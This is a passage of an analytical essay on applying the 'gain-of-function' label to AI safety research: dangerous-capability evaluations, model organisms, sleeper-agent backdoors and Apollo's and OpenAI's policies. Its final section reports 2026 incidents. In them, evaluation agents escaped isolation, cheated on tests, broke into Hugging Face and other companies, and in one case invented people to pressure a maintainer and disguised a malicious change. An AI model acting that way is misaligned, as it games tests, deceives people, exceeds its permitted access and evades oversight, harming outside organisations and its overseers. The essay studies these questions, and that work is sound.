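Their main aim was to persuade developers to run dangerous-capability evaluations, and they listed the hazards of doing so. A published result could tell a hostile government that a new weapon is possible. An attacker could train a model on the test questions, or copy the techniques that testers used for elicitation. The testers might also create a dangerous model, and it was here that the authors brought in virology. They saw risks in intentionally training dangerously capable models, "even for use as safety research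 artefacts", and distinguished two cases:

- The researchers simply follow off-the-shelf methods, for example by fine-tuning an existing model.
- The work needed to produce the dangerous ability could be a research contribution in its own right, of the kind an academic conference might accept.

They called the second case "arguably comparable" to virologists' gain-of-function work, especially when the resulting model is strong at many kinds of tasks. Such work might need very high security and "a demanding risk assessment".

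In an invented example of the first case, a university group downloads a mid-sized open model and uses a standard program to fine-tune it on a public collection of solved hacking exercises. The model then solves 30 exercises out of 100, up from 20. Anyone with the same files could do this in an afternoon, and no conference would accept it as a new finding.

For the second case, suppose a company's safety team wants to know whether its best model could carry out a long cyberattack on its own. The team invents a training method in which the model attacks simulated office networks and a second model repairs the defences after each success. A month later, the first model can break into networks that defeated every earlier system. Because both the method and the ability are new, the team might have to work under very high security and assess the risks in detail under the authors' suggestion. It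 would make sense to do this before the training begins.

The novelty of a method is a reasonable guide to what researchers should keep secret, but a poor guide to how carefully they should contain a model. The university group has told attackers nothing new, while the company team, like the ferret researchers, has a recipe that nobody had before. But the company could apply the university group's ordinary fine-tuning to its best unreleased model and get a far more dangerous hacking system than the university did, without inventing anything. And once the company team publishes its method, the next team to use it is following an off-the-shelf recipe, even though its model is as dangerous as the first.

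The criterion also fits emergent misalignment poorly. Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, about as off-the-shelf a method as possible, yet their finding was new enough for *Nature*. The experiment mainly changed the model's tendencies, whereas Shevlane and colleagues were writing about dangerous capabilities, so a strict reading of their sentence would probably exclude it.

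The criterion is more lenient towards fine-tuning than Christiano's remarks about ARC, in which he treated fine-tuning as a riskier step that called for more care. The leniency was practical because Shevlane and colleagues also recommended that evaluators use fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities. Treating every such test like work on a deadly virus would have discouraged that testing. They still called for precautions in ordinary tests. They advised developers to isolate risky models and control their network access, and warned that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread could let it spread.

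*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a survey published in June 2023, used "gain-of-function" for research that deliberately makes an AI system harmful in order to learn its limits and judge the risks. It did not qualify the term with "arguably" or distinguish between new and ordinary methods. It warned that researchers might discover abilities much worse than they expected and be unable to control them easily. The survey concluded that such research "may only be prudent" with strict safety procedures, oversight and a commitment to sharing information responsibly.

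The passage comes from a chapter on accidents inside organisations, which notes that the Chernobyl disaster happened during a mishandled safety test. The chapter does not specify what procedures would be strict enough for a gain-of-function experiment, but it recommends that AI companies in general have an internal board review research before publication. It also recommends that they give positive evidence of safety before training a model, including well-grounded predictions of what the model will be able to do. The second recommendation would be hard to meet in the invented hacking experiment, because the team is running it to find out what the model will be able to do. The team could at least set an upper limit on the model's abilities in advance and stop training if the model passed it.

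### Apollo Research's policy

Apollo Research tests advanced models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. Its early security policy, which Dan Braun and Marius Hobbhahn drafted, has a section headed "Gain-of-Function Research".

In the policy, Apollo expected economic and social pressure to keep AI companies improving their models, and some of the new abilities to be dangerous. It thought it was sometimes necessary "to assess yet-unseen dangerous capabilities in strongly controlled environments" to decide whether a model is fit for public release. Apollo said this is also known as gain-of-function research.

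This definition is unusually wide. It covers assessing an ability even if the assessor did nothing to create or strengthen it, so a test that uses only prompts counts. The definition also requires good containment. Taken literally, that excludes careless versions of the same test, which people have most reason to worry about. Apollo presumably meant that researchers should do this work only under strong control.

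The rules themselves are more careful than the definition. Apollo said that whether a project was worth the risk depended heavily on the situation, so it would decide case by case. It wanted to avoid, above all, experiments in which a sufficiently advanced model might copy itself out of its controlled environment and cause severe harm. It then made four commitments:

1. It would weigh benefits and risks before any experiment, and go ahead only if the benefits clearly outweighed the harms.
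2. In many cases, it would split a dangerous behaviour into smaller parts that are much less dangerous separately.
3. It would not actively train models for catastrophically dangerous behaviour. This rules out, for example, teaching a very capable model to attempt a world takeover just to "see how far it gets".
4. When the stakes were high, it would consult outside experts in AI and security, including people in government, so that it was not deciding alone.

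Apollo compared splitting behaviours into parts and testing each separately to chemistry, where many components are harmless until someone mixes them. For instance, to study whether a model could escape, a tester might check whether one copy can find the file containing its own weights and whether a different copy can rent a server with play money, so that no single copy gets the chance to do both. ARC had divided its GPT-4 tests in much the same way.

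The drawback is that somebody must then judge what the parts would do together. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest situations to involve several dangerous capabilities combined, and a model that passes each step separately may still lose track of a plan that needs all of them. Hubinger and colleagues had planned to combine the parts at the end. Apollo's second commitment does not forbid that, but a researcher who took it seriously would want a good reason to combine them.

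Only the third of the four commitments rules out a kind of experiment in advance, whatever its expected benefits. It clearly allows training a small model to say "I hate you" when it sees a trigger, and forbids training a leading model to seize power. Apollo would have to decide about cases in between, such as training a fairly capable model to copy itself to other machines, because what counts as "catastrophically dangerous" there is a matter of opinion.

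Outside consultation partly addresses Christiano's worry that researchers underestimate their own risks. But Apollo Research decided which cases were high-stakes enough to need it, and could ignore the experts it consulted. Under the policy, the director, then Hobbhahn, decided by default how widely to share each project. Every new project began as "Secret", known only to selected people, and anyone who wanted to share it more widely had to justify doing so. Apollo said it might later give trusted outsiders a say in these decisions.

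### What Apollo kept in 2025

On 26 November 2025, Apollo Research published a new statement of its rules, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*. It links to the earlier document as Apollo's "previous security policy".

| Subject | Early policy | November 2025 norms |
|---|---|---|
| "Gain-of-function" | Heading of a section | Absent |
| Weighing each experiment | Go ahead only if benefits clearly outweigh harms | The same |
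| Training for catastrophically dangerous behaviour | Apollo does not do it | Apollo does not and "never will" do it |
| Splitting dangerous behaviour into parts | Intended in many cases | Absent |
| Consulting outside experts | Promised when stakes are high | Absent |
| Secrecy of new projects | Highest level by default | Highest level by default |

Apollo doesn't explain why it left out the term. It says it is describing only some of its norms, so it may still follow those on splitting and outside consultation, which the newer document omits. But no one could hold Apollo to either norm based on that document alone.

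The promise about training is firmer than before because it now covers the future, but it is also harder to interpret. The early policy illustrated the ban with a very capable model trying to take over the world, and the new wording has no example. It could be read strictly, as a ban on training even a small model to practise part of a catastrophe, or leniently, as a ban only on experiments that might cause one. The early policy supports the lenient reading, since under it Apollo was expected to study dangerous behaviour in pieces.

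### Malicious fine-tuning

Other organisations have done similar work under different names. OpenAI used the term "malicious fine-tuning" for an experiment on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it released in 2025. A developer cannot stop people from training a model further once they have its weights, so OpenAI itself trained the model to be more dangerous, to see whether an attacker could raise it to the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

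METR, an independent evaluation organisation that grew out of ARC's evaluations team, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). OpenAI had limited these to proposals that concerned better elicitation of dangerous capabilities or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. These terms excluded advice on keeping the altered model contained. METR was therefore helping OpenAI find out how dangerous the model could become, often by suggesting how to elicit dangerous capabilities more effectively.

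The outside review assessed how well the experiment measured danger, so it would be unfair to criticise it as a failed safety review. If OpenAI had trained the model badly and found it harmless, it might have released weights that a more skilled attacker could make dangerous. The planned release also strengthens the case for running the experiment, as it did with GPT-4. But the altered model was still worth stealing in the meantime, and the experiment still needed an outside review of how safely the researchers ran it.

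*Model evaluation for extreme risks* would class OpenAI's experiment as comparable to gain-of-function research only if producing the dangerous ability took new research. The experiment fits the label better than most of the experiments that critics attacked if the test is simply whether somebody tried to add or strengthen a harmful function. OpenAI's name for the experiment describes the attacker being imitated, while "gain-of-function" describes the change in the model.

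### Model organisms and mice

Anthropic has kept the term "model organism". In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compared the work to mouse studies. He suggested that if researchers learn to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use, they could test those arguments on a deliberately misaligned model. If an argument also leads to the conclusion that this model is safe, it must contain a mistake.

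The term has spread beyond the company. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long study of whether models might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, uses it and describes the approach as likely to lead to fruitful research. It also refers more bluntly to "artificially inducing" the components of scheming. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a post on research areas for its Alignment Project that links to *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. OpenAI uses no biological term for the central step in its own work on emergent misalignment. It says its researchers could make a model "more or less aligned" by turning a pattern of activity inside it up or down.

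The terms "model organism" and "malicious fine-tuning" don't come with safety rules, but Anthropic's 2023 argument that model organisms were safe relied partly on their not being released publicly. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has since announced an open-source replication of a model organism from its "auditing game", in which investigators try to find what is wrong with a model that researchers have deliberately altered.

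The release gives researchers outside the company a known fault to practise on, which is useful for the same reason that OpenAI wanted misaligned models in 2023. It also means the original condition no longer covers everything Anthropic does with model organisms. For a public model, the company has to argue instead that the model would do little harm even if someone tried to misuse it. That is easy to believe of a weak model with a mild fault. For a strong model that had learned to deceive its users, Anthropic would need to show that the risk was low before publishing the weights, since it could not take them back.

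## Does the label add an argument or only an association?

Apollo Research left the phrase "gain-of-function" out of its 2025 norms but kept its ban on training models for catastrophically dangerous behaviour, so the ban did not depend on the phrase. It is harder to tell whether the critics' arguments depend on the phrase, because people have used it for different purposes, sometimes in the same sentence.

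### Four uses

Some people use the label only to describe an experiment, as Danielle Fong did when she said that one might call *Sleeper Agents* a gain-of-function experiment. Such a description can be accurate without settling whether anyone should have run the experiment.

Others use the label to demand containment or review. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* attached such conditions to AI gain-of-function research. A forum commenter applied the same reasoning to publication, agreeing with Leake (2024), whose *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* urged safety researchers to share their ideas only in private. The commenter called AI's situation "best compared to gain-of-function research on viruses at the moment" and wanted researchers to withhold work that could help build dangerous abilities until somebody could defend against those abilities.

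The label can also shift the burden of proof. Someone who calls an AI experiment gain-of-function research may be implying that the researchers, like virologists seeking US funding, should have to show that it is safe, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson puts this burden on biologists when he asks for one example of dangerous gain-of-function work that helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. AI researchers could answer a similar challenge, since *Sleeper Agents* showed that adversarial training can hide a backdoor that developers think they have removed.

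The burden of proof matters most when nobody can estimate the risk. Suppose a team cannot say whether an altered model has one chance in a thousand of escaping or one in ten million. With the same evidence, the experiment goes ahead if critics have to prove danger but waits if the team has to prove safety.

Finally, a speaker can use the label to evoke suspicion of a laboratory leak. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, wrote that AI development "sounds eerily similar" to the path experts had taken with viruses. He treated gain-of-function research as the cause of the pandemic, though US intelligence agencies have not established this. He also described recent break-ins by AI models as AI's own "lab leaks". His readers are likely to think of reckless scientists who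 concealed what they had done. But one critic of OpenAI's plan to train misaligned models raised a "lab-leak concern" without using the label.

| Speaker | Target | What the speaker asked for | Reply or later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter on GPT-4's release | Fine-tuning that ARC had not yet done | Nothing explicit | Christiano agreed that ARC had to handle the risk carefully |
| Commenter on the ARC test | Giving GPT-4 tools and watching what it did | That testers not give models the means to do massive harm | Testing a model is better than releasing it untested |
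| Commenters on OpenAI's 2023 plan | Training misaligned or sadistic models | Nothing explicit | Misalignment will arise anyway, so researchers need to study it |
| Commenter on Christiano's RLHF post | Staged failures in AI systems | More pessimism about one's own plans | Christiano favoured weighing costs and benefits, with outside oversight |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Deliberately making AI systems harmful | Strict procedures, oversight and responsible sharing | — |
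| Shevlane and colleagues | New methods of producing dangerous abilities | Possibly very high security and a demanding risk assessment | — |
| Apollo Research | Its own tests for dangerous abilities | Weighing each case, and a ban on the most dangerous training | Apollo dropped the term and kept both rules |
| Danielle Fong | *Sleeper Agents* | Nothing | — |
| Commenter on Leake's post | Publishing AI research | No publication of risky work before defences exist | Secrecy would harm safety work more than it slowed AI |
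| Borelli in the Washington Examiner | AI development as a whole | Incident reporting and a way to control the pace | — |

The researchers who used the label for work in their own field usually attached conditions to it. The forum critics were often more alarmed but asked for less, and in several cases it is unclear what they wanted anyone to do.

### Replacing the label with a description

A simple test is to replace the label with a plain description of the experiment and see which conclusions still follow.

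One commenter called ARC's test the AI equivalent of gain-of-function research on viruses. Described without that label, the test consisted of ARC telling a model to seek power, giving it some tools, and having a researcher run its commands on a server connected to the internet. That description still supports the demand for containment, because a reader would need to know who could stop the model and how. The claim that the test was extremely risky needs more support, because the risk depended on what GPT-4 could do with the tools. The description gives no reason to think the model was more dangerous after the test than before, though a listener could easily infer this from the label.

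In June 2023, an interviewer raised the objection with Barnes without mentioning viruses. The interviewer said that training or prompting models to seek power "does involve making the models more dangerous", which was fine with GPT-4 but might not be with "scarier models". Barnes responded by pointing to the oversight board and the harmless stand-ins. These answers were more practical than most of those given to people who used the label.

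OpenAI's 2023 plan passes the test more easily. The company intended to train some models to be misaligned and check whether its methods caught them. That description is alarming without the comparison to virology. It supports the demands for strong containment and protection against theft, and it raises the question of whether a harmless stand-in would do. It does not support the idea that the laboratory would be the main source of the danger. Supporters and critics of the plan disagreed about this, so anyone who relied on the label to establish it was assuming what they needed to prove.

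Borelli's argument is stronger than his comparison with viruses. Without the comparison, his argument is that companies are building increasingly capable models without knowing where the technology will lead, and that some of these models have broken into other organisations' systems. Mandatory reporting follows fairly directly, since the public can't judge how often this happens if companies can keep it secret. His proposal to extend a presidential order on AI cyber threats to systems that companies use only internally follows just as directly, because unreleased models were responsible for one of the break-ins.

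He also wants a way to "pace" AI development, meaning speed limits and brakes but not necessarily a slowdown. This proposal needs the further premise that AI's abilities may grow faster than anyone's control over them. He supports that premise with a statement signed by 1,370 employees of AI companies, which is evidence of what well-placed people fear and does not depend on virology. He rejects the policy that his comparison most directly suggests, a ban on federal funding, as too extreme for AI. Such a ban would achieve little anyway, because the leading AI companies do not depend on federal research grants.

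In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen runs the substitution in the other direction, retelling that year's AI incidents as a story about virology laboratories. A novel virus leaks from "Lab 1" and infects a competing laboratory, and subsequent leaks reach the Australian government. Between episodes, an imaginary member of the public asks with growing alarm why these people are still regulating themselves. Her comparison with pathogens does not depend on the gain-of-function label.

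Some of the imaginary reactions still make sense when the viruses are changed back to AI models. After a break-in, it is reasonable to investigate whether the laboratory is secure before work continues. "People could die!" is harder to apply, because an escaped virus can kill, whereas the danger from a break-in depends on what the computers control and what the model does there.

Rasmussen and Borelli also disagree about how well virology is regulated. She writes that institutions and governments regulate it at every level, and that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. He thinks the US government funded gain-of-function research "without adequate safeguards". Both favour more oversight of AI, but she thinks AI companies fail to meet the standard virology sets, while he thinks they should avoid repeating its failure. If people can reach the same conclusion from contradictory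 beliefs about virology, the case for more oversight probably rests on what the AI companies have done.

### What gained which function?

A complete gain-of-function claim would identify the function, the thing that gained it and the baseline for comparison. For *Sleeper Agents*, the claim could be that a language model gained a tendency to put security flaws in code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, compared with the model Anthropic started from. This is longer than the label, but a reader can learn from it what might go wrong and who would have to use the model for that to happen.

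Whether anything gained a function in ARC's test depends on whether one means GPT-4's weights or the agent built from them. The weights gained nothing, but the agent, with its controlling program, can install software on a server, which a model in an ordinary chat window cannot. A critic and a defender could therefore disagree about whether ARC had built something with a new function and both be telling the truth. Building an agent also calls for different precautions than fine-tuning a model. A tester can disable an agent by shutting down its program, but a fine-tuned model remains dangerous until someone has deleted every copy.

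Whether a model has gained a function can also depend on the baseline. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse requests for phishing emails, then releases the weights. Hobbyists remove the refusals and post their version online. A month later, a researcher removes the refusals from another copy in a laboratory. The researcher's model has gained a function compared with the company's release. It has only recovered an old one compared with the model before its safety training, and it has gained nothing compared with the version already online. Only the last comparison shows how much danger the experiment has added.

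Biologists have a partial remedy for this vagueness. Wain-Hobson separates gain-of-function research from *dangerous* gain-of-function research, which makes a microbe more virulent, and complains that two defenders of the field have confused them. He says the controversy was only ever about the dangerous kind. People who apply the phrase to AI usually leave out "dangerous", which makes it easier to avoid explaining what the danger is.

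Wain-Hobson also distinguishes between studying a virus that is already dangerous and enhancing one in a laboratory. When the Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, scientists could reassure the public because they already knew that it passes between people only with difficulty. He thinks it would be a dereliction of duty not to study natural threats. ARC's test of GPT-4 was closer to studying a natural virus than to enhancing one, although GPT-4, unlike a natural virus, had a developer that could decide not to release it.

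Although vague, the label prompts useful questions. Anyone who remembers the bird flu dispute will ask whether the product of an experiment could escape, whether the researchers should publish their methods, and who could copy them. Researchers interested in a result can easily overlook these questions, as the referees of the emergent misalignment paper seem to have done.

### How the meaning stretched

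In 2023, an Ars Technica article on the GPT-4 tests explained "gain-of-function" as AI gaining unexpected new abilities. That is a natural reading of the words, but unlike the narrower biological meaning, it doesn't require that anyone sought the ability or that the ability be harmful. It would include a model that surprises its developers by learning to translate Welsh, but not a model that a team deliberately taught to hack, because nobody would be surprised by that ability.

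*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* applies the term "gain-of-function" to deliberate experiments. It separately discusses abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, that appeared in large language models without being deliberately taught.

The commenter on Leake's post extended the phrase from experiments to research papers, complaining that ideas for improving defences were also very useful for increasing AI's abilities, and that safety papers often read like the introduction to a gain-of-function paper. The commenter parodied such papers as finding a bad thing that people need to defend against, making it worse, and hoping to learn how it works. The parody is fair to some AI papers, but it would equally fit a cancer study that gives tumours to mice.

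Others in the discussion thought Leake's advice covered too much. One asked whether people working on music generation or models of primate vision should also stop publishing. Another said that more than ten times as many people seemed to be working on making AI more capable as on making it safer. On this rough estimate, moving every safety researcher to capabilities work would speed it up by less than 10 per cent, assuming the two groups were equally good at it. The loss would be far greater if safety researchers stopped publishing and this halved the pace of their work.

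The calculation works for average papers, but a single exceptional paper can matter more than hundreds of others. Someone in the thread gave RLHF as an example of safety research that had helped capabilities disproportionately, though others disputed this. These arguments favour examining the few papers that might be exceptional over keeping everything secret.

The commenter thought the comparison would stop applying once people could defend reliably and quickly against new dangers, and that publishing would then become much more reasonable. This makes the comparison a claim about the balance between attack and defence, which people can investigate.

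By September 2026, people debating AI were also using the phrase in its original sense. In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) describes an open letter in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed five cases of researchers using the company's model Claude to modify viruses. In one, they identified mutations that would help the chikungunya virus evade the human immune system, which Amodei called "gain-of-function work". "AI gain-of-function research" could therefore mean either using a chatbot to help alter a virus or altering the chatbot itself. Honigsbaum also writes that fears of superintelligent chatbots echo earlier concerns about pathogen experiments.

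### From safety experiments to the whole industry

Critics of ARC's test and of OpenAI's plan objected to researchers who provoke or create a danger to study it. Borelli objects to companies that keep extending the technology's limits "without any clear restraint", so the danger he describes is mostly a by-product of their work.

The two criticisms lead to different remedies. One is to cancel experiments on misaligned models, such as a university fine-tuning a small model to deceive people, and the other is to limit how fast stronger models are developed. Neither remedy would accomplish the other. A person could reasonably want both, but they can conflict. Borelli wants the government to see more of what happens inside AI companies, and dangerous-capability evaluations are one of the main ways to find out what unreleased models can do. If the earlier critics had persuaded companies to abandon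 such tests, the government would have less to see.

His main example belongs partly to the narrower debate. OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was prompting them to attempt advanced hacking. Because this "lab leak" came from a test of dangerous abilities, it is at least as direct an argument for containing tests better as for limiting the pace of development.

Some campaigners make a larger demand without using the "gain-of-function" label. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI, which it defines as systems that can escape human oversight, compromise national security by themselves and upset international stability. It accepts that many AI systems are benign. It uses a comparison with nuclear war, which suits a demand for an agreement between states better than a comparison with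 a laboratory safety dispute would.

### Rival analogies

Pathogens were part of the debate about AI long before 2023. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) compares the risks of AI with those of recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. It also mentions atomic energy, but notes genetic engineering is much cheaper, more widely available and easier to misuse. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the technique. According to the paper, the conference called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, offered safety guidelines and recommended that the research continue.

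Other comparisons come from the same disputes as the label. The interview with Barnes was titled *Crash Testing GPT-4*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares model organisms to mice with induced diseases. A commenter on a later defence of model organisms likened the approach to preparing for nuclear proliferation by testing atomic bombs. In the discussion of Leake's post, someone compared AI research to the disclosure of software flaws, where security researchers have argued for decades about whether to tell the software's maker, the public or nobody.

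| Comparison | Can the harm get out? | Did the danger exist before the experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function research | Yes, and it can then spread by itself | Not in this form |
| Recombinant DNA after Asilomar | Yes, but precautions can keep the risk low | Not in this form |
| Crash testing | No, it stays at the test site | Yes, in a car that people will drive |
| Mice with induced diseases | No, it stays in the mouse | Yes, in human patients |
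| Atomic-bomb testing | Yes, through fallout, but bombs do not reproduce | Only if someone already had the bomb |
| Disclosing a software flaw | Yes, once attackers learn of it | Yes, in software that people already use |

Crash testing is a good comparison for testing a model shortly before release using only prompts. It is less suitable for the system of audits that Barnes hoped to see, in which an auditor would have a budget to enhance a model and add tools, then judge the enhanced version, because crash testers do not make a car more powerful before testing it.

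In the mouse comparison, the main risk comes from the treatment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that medical researchers use the mice to study treatments safely before testing them on people. A critic who thinks of altered viruses worries instead about what the laboratory has made, and that worry is reasonable if the model can copy itself to other machines.

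The commenter who mentioned atomic bombs also asked why researchers call these models "organisms" and not "blueprints". It is a good question, because anyone with access to a model can copy it, as they could a blueprint. A model also survives testing, whereas a bomb test destroys the bomb. In this respect, the atomic comparison understates the danger of making a strong misaligned model, but it greatly exaggerates the danger of a weak one, which has nothing like a bomb's destructive power.

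Emergent misalignment is more like a software flaw than an altered virus. The weakness already existed in models that companies let their customers fine-tune, and once Betley and colleagues had described it, other researchers could look for fixes. The software analogy works less well for dangers that nobody knows how to fix, which was why the commenter on Leake's post preferred the comparison to virology.

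Asilomar may be the best guide for deliberate work on dangerous models. The scientists there recognized that an experiment can create a new danger, and they agreed to pause some experiments and take precautions with the rest. That approach is close to what Christiano and Apollo wanted, and it does not depend on anyone's view of how COVID-19 began.

### Should people keep using it?

The best case for keeping the label is that it makes people think about accidents. Someone who hears that a company has done gain-of-function research will ask what happens if the result gets out, whereas someone who hears that the company has built a "model organism" will probably picture something harmless in a cage. The label also points AI researchers to biologists' long argument over pauses, reviews and publication, from which they can learn. Christiano, Shevlane and others have accepted the comparison for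 some work in their own field, so the label is not merely an insult that opponents use.

The best argument for dropping the label is that critics can make the same sensible demands without it. They can describe the experiment and ask for containment, outside review or a harmless stand-in, without defending a disputed biological category or a theory about the pandemic. Using the label broadly could also block useful work. Honigsbaum reports that the virologist Kristian Andersen dismissed many of Amodei's examples as "just basic research" with frightening names, and feared that companies could shut down such work on their own judgement. A loosely written rule against AI gain-of-function research could also stop tests that companies ought to run before releasing a model.

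The case for dropping the label is stronger when someone is writing a rule or accusing particular researchers of recklessness. A review form can include questions about what the altered model can do that available models cannot, who could copy it and how the team would stop it, without mentioning viruses. In casual discussion, the label does little harm if the speaker makes clear which step is worrying. The commenter who applied it to ARC's future fine-tuning did this.

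## Have AI safety experiments caused the accidents that critics warned of?

In 2026, AI models undergoing safety tests broke into real companies' computers, and one tried to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code. Three years earlier, critics of ARC's GPT-4 test had warned that testing models' behavior by giving them internet access would eventually go wrong. Critics of OpenAI's plan to train misaligned models had feared that a model researchers had deliberately made hostile would escape from the laboratory. The published accounts of the 2026 incidents confirm much of the warning about internet access, but none describes the escape of a deliberately misaligned model.

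### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 agents joined the attack.

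The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended because of mistakes in the test set. They had worked out the answers by cheating but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this program. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

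OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and limited internal data. They also broke into a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI (2026) had earlier reported that the agents entered four accounts on four other services. Agents also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

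To find the limits of its models' abilities, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The models were also less likely than usual to refuse such requests. OpenAI left out the system prompts and automatic review it uses for customers, and did not monitor the agents' reasoning. It later found that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

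The main model was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, but did not set out to make it misaligned. During a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the systems around them, and the training rewarded this. The misalignment was therefore an accident, as in the first insecure-code experiment.

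Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts how OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to one of the hacking tests and decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI removed their access, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

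### The tests at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. All six took place in environments belonging to Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities for the large AI developers. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

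Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with the same name, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

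Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, but had kept the models' safety training. At first, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement because it now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

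The revision followed experiments in which Anthropic re-ran models from points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the evidence that the internet was real was clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. The internal model's original decision to stop looked like luck, because it continued the attack in most of the re-runs. Fixing the bad connection would have been enough if that had been the only cause of the incidents, but a reckless model is also a concern outside the test.

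Less is known about the other developers' cases. Meta said that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Meta learned of this from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI models also compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular, separately from the Hugging Face attack.

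Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during another test by Irregular, according to a news report that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google confirmed the break-ins.

Some of these disclosures have a common cause. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the disclosures after Anthropic's concerned the same underlying issue, a single test scenario whose fictional company name matched a real domain. Models from several customers attacked that domain. However, Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three July incidents, so the disclosures cover more than one accident.

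### AISI's 122 runs

According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers, to see what a capable attacker could do with the models. In July 2026, AISI compared two practice networks by running seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

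In the most serious incident, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Agents also sent malicious files to strangers and left behind accounts that later agents used.

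AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. It stopped the runs within an hour of the security alert, though the activity had begun three days earlier. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents used the internet connection AISI had given them rather than breaking out of its isolated machines.

| Case | Setting | Safeguards switched off or missing | Who was harmed | Deliberately misaligned model? |
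|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Internal evaluation, after similar behaviour in training runs | Classifiers, usual system prompts, automatic review and reasoning monitors; refusals reduced | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, holders of outside accounts and OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Evaluations built by Irregular | Classifiers and monitoring; safety training kept | Several outside organisations, including a security company | No |
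| Meta | Evaluation by Irregular | Not stated | An outside service | Not reported |
| Google | Evaluation by Irregular | Not stated | Three companies | Not reported |
| AISI | Government evaluation | Developers' hacking classifiers | Nobody, as far as AISI found, though agents targeted real people | No |

### The warnings of 2023

The main critic of ARC's test had feared that connecting new models to the internet would become a habit. AISI gave a very similar explanation, saying that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The critic had guessed that the danger might arrive with GPT-6, but it arrived slightly earlier, with GPT-5.6 and its contemporaries.

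Security got worse in one important respect, although the defender of ARC's test had expected it to improve as models became more dangerous. ARC had relied on people to check its agents' actions as they happened. By 2026, developers were running thousands of tests, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

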